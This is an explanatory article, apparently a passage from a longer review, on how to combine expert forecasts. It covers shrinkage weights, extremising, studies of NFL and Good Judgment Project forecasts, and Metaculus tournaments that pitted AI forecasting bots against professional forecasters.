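A gradual form of shrinkage towards equal weights had a lower squared error than the plain average in 14 of the 15 combinations of series and horizon. The reductions reached 7%, and eight of them were significant at the 10% level. Lee and Lee's own method applies the penalty to each forecast's deviation from the average. The results of its gradual version ranged from a 13% gain to a 9% loss. Lee and Lee tried several variants of each method on the same ten years of test data, so the best figures probably owe a little to luck.

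The point towards which the weights shrink need not be equality. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, start from weights based on past accuracy and then reduce the weight of forecasts that are far from today's consensus. In the simplest version, they minimise

$$\sum_iw_i^2(f_i-\bar f)^2+\lambda\sum_i(w_i-s_i)^2,$$

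where $\bar f$ is the centre of the forecasts, $s_i$ is the starting weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards it. Take forecasts of 100, 102 and 110, equal starting weights and $\lambda=20$. The new weights are 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20, and the combined forecast falls from 104 to 103. A very large $\lambda$ would bring it back to 104.

Su and colleagues report that the method beat the alternatives they tried on M5 entries and on the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They also prove that its error shrinks at the same rate as the plain average's as the number of experts grows. This suggests that the method is safe, but gives no reason to expect it to beat the plain average. The proof also assumes that the experts' forecasts are independent draws around a common mean, which poorly describes forecasters who read the same news.

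### When are learned weights worth it?

The formula $(m-1)/T$ gives a rough answer for stable conditions. If perfect weights would improve on the average by a fraction $G$, least-squares weights break even after about $(m-1)/G$ rounds:

| Experts | $G$ = 2.5% | $G$ = 5% | $G$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 7 | 240 | 120 | 30 |
| 28 | 1,080 | 540 | 135 |

Rules that start from equal weights and never assign negative ones can match the plain average after fewer rounds, as AdaHedge did with 1,000 experts and 48 quarters of data. But each round adds less information when forecast errors overlap, as they do when a forecaster predicts four weeks ahead every week.

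Nobody knows $G$ in advance, and estimates of it from past data tend to be too high. Weights fitted to past errors do better on those errors than the true best weights would, by about another $(m-1)/T$. A forecaster should therefore want the fitted weights to have beaten the average on past data by at least $2(m-1)/T$, or about 15% for 28 experts and a year of daily forecasts.

Differences in skill matter most in the formula for two forecasters because they are squared. If the second forecaster's errors had a standard deviation of 15 instead of 11, equal weights would give an error variance of 141, compared with 100 for using the first forecaster alone. A dozen rounds would usually be enough to tell which forecaster was better. In two French pools, equal weights did much worse than BOA on temperature, where some experts were deliberately extreme, but nearly as well on electricity load, where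 the three experts were similarly accurate.

Weights can sometimes be learned from other series when the one being forecast has too few rounds. The M4 runner-up learned weights from thousands of series at once. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) train a neural network on simulated series, each a mixture of two standard types of model. The network learns to combine the two types without any record for the series being forecast. Its forecasts were competitive with equal weights on real data and sometimes better.

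More data of this kind does not help if the ranking of the experts keeps changing. A simple check is to split the past into blocks, learn the weights on each block and see whether they would have beaten the plain average on the next one. Under the three-to-one rule, winning on slightly more than half the blocks is not enough, because the weights lose more after a reversal than they gain before it. The check can also miss a change that has not happened yet. In the COVID-19 Hub, trained weights for cases looked good until April 2021, partly because of one strong model whose team stopped submitting forecasts that June.

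## Does aggregation help when the forecasters are people or AI agents?

The teams in the COVID-19 Hub forecast the same quantities every week. In a *question tournament*, people or AI agents give probabilities for separate events, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March. Combining forecasts also helps in these tournaments, mostly with simple rules, because there is much less data for learning weights. But adding many weak forecasters can undo the gain.

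### Short records and late outcomes

A single yes-or-no outcome says little about a forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability and another is always ten percentage points too high. On questions where the true probability is near one half, the second forecaster's squared error is higher by 0.01 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.1 per question. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 400 questions.

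Few tournaments have that many questions. The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasting agents, or "bots". Its spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

The outcomes also arrive late, and the early ones are unrepresentative. A question about whether something will happen by March can resolve "yes" in January, but it usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. The first outcomes therefore include too many events that happened, and weights learned from them favour forecasters who lean towards "yes". In a 2025 Metaculus survey, one bot maker said that tuning a mix of models on early-resolving questions had not worked well.

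Forecasters also skip questions. Metaculus ranks bots by their total *peer score*, which compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question. A skipped question adds zero, the score of an average forecaster, much like a round in which an expert makes no forecast under the rule for sleeping experts. In spring 2026, one bot's average score was good enough for the top five, but it came 41st because it answered only 51 questions.

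### Medians, recency and extremising

The *median* needs no past outcomes and protects against a few wild forecasts, as it did in the COVID-19 Hub. If five people give an event 3%, 5%, 6%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 23% and the median is 6%. Discounting the 90% forecast helps if the fifth person misread the question, but hurts if that person alone saw this morning's news.

On questions that stay open for weeks, organisers often give recent forecasts more weight, since older ones miss the latest news. Metaculus publishes a recency-weighted median of all forecasters' predictions on its main site. This "community prediction" has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. Organisers can also weight forecasters by their past scores, if the records are long enough.

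*Extremising* pushes the combined probability towards 0 or 1. One version averages the log odds, as the logarithmic pool does, and multiplies the result by a factor $a>1$:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\frac aN\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Moving the average forecast further from 50% can help when people hold different evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and three people each find an independent piece of evidence that raises their probability to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who had all three would multiply the odds by $(7/3)^3=12.7$ and forecast 93%. The average of the three forecasts is only 70%, and raising its odds to the power $a=3$ corrects it exactly. But if all three people read the same article, 70% is already right, and the same adjustment makes the forecast badly overconfident.

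The formula can move the forecast in the wrong direction, because it pushes away from 50% rather than from where people started. If everyone starts at 10% and three separate pieces of evidence each justify 20%, the three together justify 56%. With $a=3$, the formula turns 20% into 1.5%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give a second reason to make the plain mean more extreme. Probabilities can't go beyond 0 or 1, so errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards the middle. For example, if the right answer is 95% and three people say 72%, 95% and 99.3%, their errors are symmetric in log odds, but the mean is 89%. The median is still 95%, so it needs no correction for this effect, though it may need one if people hold different evidence.

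### Five seasons of American football

*An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2012) is an early comparison of aggregation rules. It tested them on 1,319 National Football League games from the 2000 to 2004 seasons, using forecasts from an online contest in which entrants gave the probability $p$ that a team would win. The score for each game was $100-400(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the team won and 0 if it lost. A forecast of 50% therefore always scored zero, and a certain forecast scored 100 if right and −300 if wrong.

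Most entrants would have done better by answering 50% every time, since the median total was negative in every season. Yet the plain average of their forecasts scored between 2,561 and 3,371. Even the average of only the entrants who finished below zero would have placed between 23rd and 78th. Many entrants gave extreme probabilities too often, and averaging made the forecasts less extreme. The contest may have encouraged extreme forecasts, because only the top few won prizes, and a gamble is more likely than an honest forecast to produce an exceptional score.

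The identity for squared error implies that the gap between the average forecast's score and the average entrant's score comes from disagreement among entrants. In 2004 the gap was 4,315 points. If everyone had forecast every game, this would mean that forecasts typically differed from the average by about 20 percentage points.

Learned weights added much less:

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
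|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of entrants | 625 | 786 | 1,257 | 1,969 | 2,231 |
| Best entrant in hindsight | 3,185 | 3,445 | 3,339 | 4,218 | 3,747 |
| Plain average | 2,561 | 2,574 | 2,562 | 3,298 | 3,371 |
| Average of the 30 best so far | 2,864 | 2,589 | 2,529 | 3,731 | 2,986 |
| Exponential weights, skipped games count as 50% | 2,801 | 2,541 | 2,406 | 3,343 | 3,099 |
| Exponential weights, skipped games left out | 2,875 | 2,644 | 2,505 | 3,442 | 3,346 |
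| "Variance" rule | 2,979 | 2,660 | 2,627 | 3,498 | 3,456 |

Over the five seasons, exponential weights scored 446 points more than the plain average when the weights left out skipped games, which is a squared error only 0.4% lower. When they counted a skipped game as a forecast of 50%, they scored 176 points less. How skipped games were treated therefore mattered more than whether the weights were equal or learned.

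Dani and colleagues tuned most of the rules on the first four seasons, so 2004 is the cleanest test. That year the plain average beat every tuned rule. They explain that bold entrants who happened to get the first games right received high weights and then lost more than they gained.

The Variance rule was the only one to beat the plain average in all five seasons. It starts from the plain average and measures how far each entrant's forecasts have typically been from it. It then gives more weight to entrants who stay close, recomputes the average, and repeats. The rule doesn't use outcomes, so late ones can't delay it, but it gives less weight to entrants who often disagree with the crowd, even if they are right. Its squared error was 0.7% below the plain average's. It beat the plain average in only one of three further tests on the roughly 100 entrants who had played for several years in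 a row.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, a much larger experiment, competed from 2011 to 2015 in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different ways of forecasting, so differences between the groups' results were unlikely to come from who was in each group.

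*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compares forecasts from more than 2,400 participants on 261 events over two seasons. Some participants traded in prediction markets, while others stated probabilities, alone or in teams. The market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts, gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and recalibrated the result. The choice of aggregation rule therefore determined which method was more accurate. Because the researchers applied all three changes together, the comparison does not show how much each one contributed.

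Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested extremising in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* by applying the formula above to forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. It beat several widely used aggregation rules. Because the formula has only one parameter to learn, the factor $a$, 69 outcomes can be enough to fit it, though they would be far too few to fit 1,300 separate weights.

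Weighting by past scores helps only if skill lasts, and in this project it did. Each year the project put its top performers into elite teams of "superforecasters". Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters remained highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. Some of this accuracy may have come from better teammates, since the elite teams also shared information.

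### AI bots against professionals

The Metaculus tournaments provide more recent evidence. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions without the bots seeing their forecasts. Metaculus combined each side into a team. For yes-or-no questions, it used the median, and for numerical questions it averaged the probability distributions. On each yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals was

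$$100\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what happened. A score of −10 means that the bots gave the outcome about nine tenths of the probability that the professionals did.

The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, levelling off at around 50 bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar pattern. The top ten bots together scored −0.26, teams of 30 or more did worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

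In the spring analysis, Metaculus ranked the bots by their total peer score on the 198 scored questions that the professionals had not answered, and then tested teams of the top two, three, four and so on against the professionals. This kept bots from getting onto a team through luck on the test questions. It is fairer than choosing the teams in hindsight, as in M6, but it is not quite an online test. The two sets of questions ran over the same months, so nobody could have known the final ranking when the first test questions closed.

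### Why the large teams did worse

A few bad forecasters may not move a team's median, but a majority can. Suppose ten strong bots have found an important news story and all give an event 90%, while weaker bots have missed it and are spread evenly between 30% and 80%. With nine weak bots in the team, the median is still 90%. With 30 it falls to about 63%, and with 163 to about 57%. If the event happens, the team with 163 weak bots scores 46 points below the ten strong bots on this question.

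The full spring pool also gave a lot of weight to near-duplicates. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots, all with the same prompt, to compare language models and search tools. Eleven used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. Such bots tend to miss the same things, and an equal-weight median counts each one in full.

The differences among the small teams could easily be noise. The ten-bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so its score must have varied by about 18 points from question to question. If the difference between the top bot and a small team varied as much, their 2.5-point gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. The four-bot team had the highest score of all, but some team size would have come first even if size made no difference.

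A few questions also strongly influence these averages. The professionals outscored the ten-bot team on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The summer gap of nearly 12 points between the top ten and the full pool is much harder to explain by chance.

In small teams, the quality of the members has mattered more than their number. A ten-bot team that Metaculus chose and combined in the same way scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, nearly 19 points lower than the spring 2026 team. The questions differed and the professionals may have changed too, but a separate benchmark also shows rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute states its main finding in the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

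Combining forecasts also seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. On the shared questions in spring, the ten professionals had an average peer score of 22.6, and the six members of the bot team that placed among the top 20 individuals averaged 18.0. The gap between these averages was 4.6 points, while the gap between the two teams was 1.25. One possible reason is that the professionals could read one another's forecasts and comments, so each forecast may already have reflected much of what the others knew. Taking the median would then add less.

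### Repeated runs, mixed models and independent bots

Bot makers also combine forecasts inside a single bot. The simplest way is to run one language model several times on the same question and average its answers, which vary from run to run. Averaging reduces this variation but not the errors that every run repeats. If the repeated error is typically 15 percentage points and the run-to-run variation is 10, the typical total error is about 18.0 points for a single run, 15.7 for the average of five runs, and 15 for the average of infinitely many, so most of the gain comes from the first few runs.

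Metaculus's in-house bots make five forecasts per question and submit an aggregate. In the 2025 Metaculus survey, one bot maker reported that five runs of a small model, o4-mini, easily beat a single run of the larger o1. The maker considered one run of a strong model too volatile. About 30% of this maker's individual runs on numerical and multiple-choice questions failed, so extra runs also made the bot more likely to submit a forecast. But the comparison changed both the model and the number of runs. A cleaner test would compare the score of an in-house bot's aggregate with the scores of its five individual forecasts.

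Mixing different models can also reduce the repeated errors. If two models each have a repeated error of 15 points and the errors are unrelated, averaging the forecasts lowers it to 10.6. The real gain is probably smaller, because the models are trained on similar text and often use the same news. The winner in the second quarter of 2025 combined five forecasts from three models. The best open-source bot in spring 2026, which came 11th, included the model Grok because its errors correlated weakly with the other models' errors.

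Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven of the platform's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, recommends combining three to seven varied runs across model families and rates the evidence for this as strong. Some of that evidence comes from testing models on questions that had already resolved, whose answers they may have seen in training or in search results. One of its examples, a four-model combination from the company Mantic, had not forecast live questions. Giving one model several "personalities" brought little or no improvement in two small trials.

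Independent bots differ in their research and code as well as their models, so combining them can also cancel mistakes that every run of one bot would share. One maker lost 80 points on one question because of a mix-up over units. That forecast would probably have had little effect on a median of several bots. However, the best bots use similar models, which makes them less independent. In spring 2026, the ten best-placed outside makers who answered the survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

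### What the bot makers' surveys found

After each tournament, Metaculus asks bot makers how their bots work. Their replies cover how a single bot combines its own forecasts, so they provide no evidence about combining forecasts from independent bots.

The evidence on aggregation is mixed. In a survey of 19 prize winners from the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that bots that combined several forecasts scored an average of 1,799 points more than those that did not (95% interval 1,017 to 2,582), after adjusting for skipped questions. The winning bot scored 6,256 points on the same scale. Metaculus' fall 2025 *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* had 39 replies, and 86% of the 29 prize winners who replied combined several forecasts.

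In spring 2026, the correlations with a bot's average score were slightly negative. Metaculus calculated them for about 40 bots that had each answered at least 100 questions:

| Practice | Correlation with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several forecasts | −0.19 | 0.236 |
| Mixing different models | −0.10 | 0.535 |
| Extremising | −0.30 | 0.055 |

None of the 33 survey features had a significant correlation after correction for the number of tests. With so few bots, a correlation of −0.19 has a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.13, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit from combining forecasts.

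The result for extremising fits the argument about evidence, since several runs that use the same news have little separate evidence to combine. But adjusting a bot's probabilities can help if the adjustment is estimated from past outcomes. In its review, Metaculus reports that *Platt scaling* lowered bots' squared error on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. This method multiplies the log odds by one estimated number and adds another, so it can make forecasts more or less extreme.

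These correlations can't show what caused a bot's score. As in other competitions, makers who combine forecasts may also have more time and money, which would make aggregation look better than it is. "Combining several forecasts" also covers different methods, such as running a weak model twice or taking the median of five strong ones.

The choice of respondents can have the opposite effect, making aggregation look useless or even harmful when it helps. Only prize winners had to answer the survey, so they made up 62% of the spring sample but 28% of all participating bot makers. A bot that wins a prize without combining forecasts probably has some other strength, such as better research, and that strength can offset the benefit of aggregation in the comparison.

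The correlations also change from one season to the next. Among prize winners in fall 2025, the score had a correlation of 0.48 with capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum, and 0.38 with carefully estimating how often similar events happen. In the somewhat broader spring sample, those correlations were −0.03 and 0.02.
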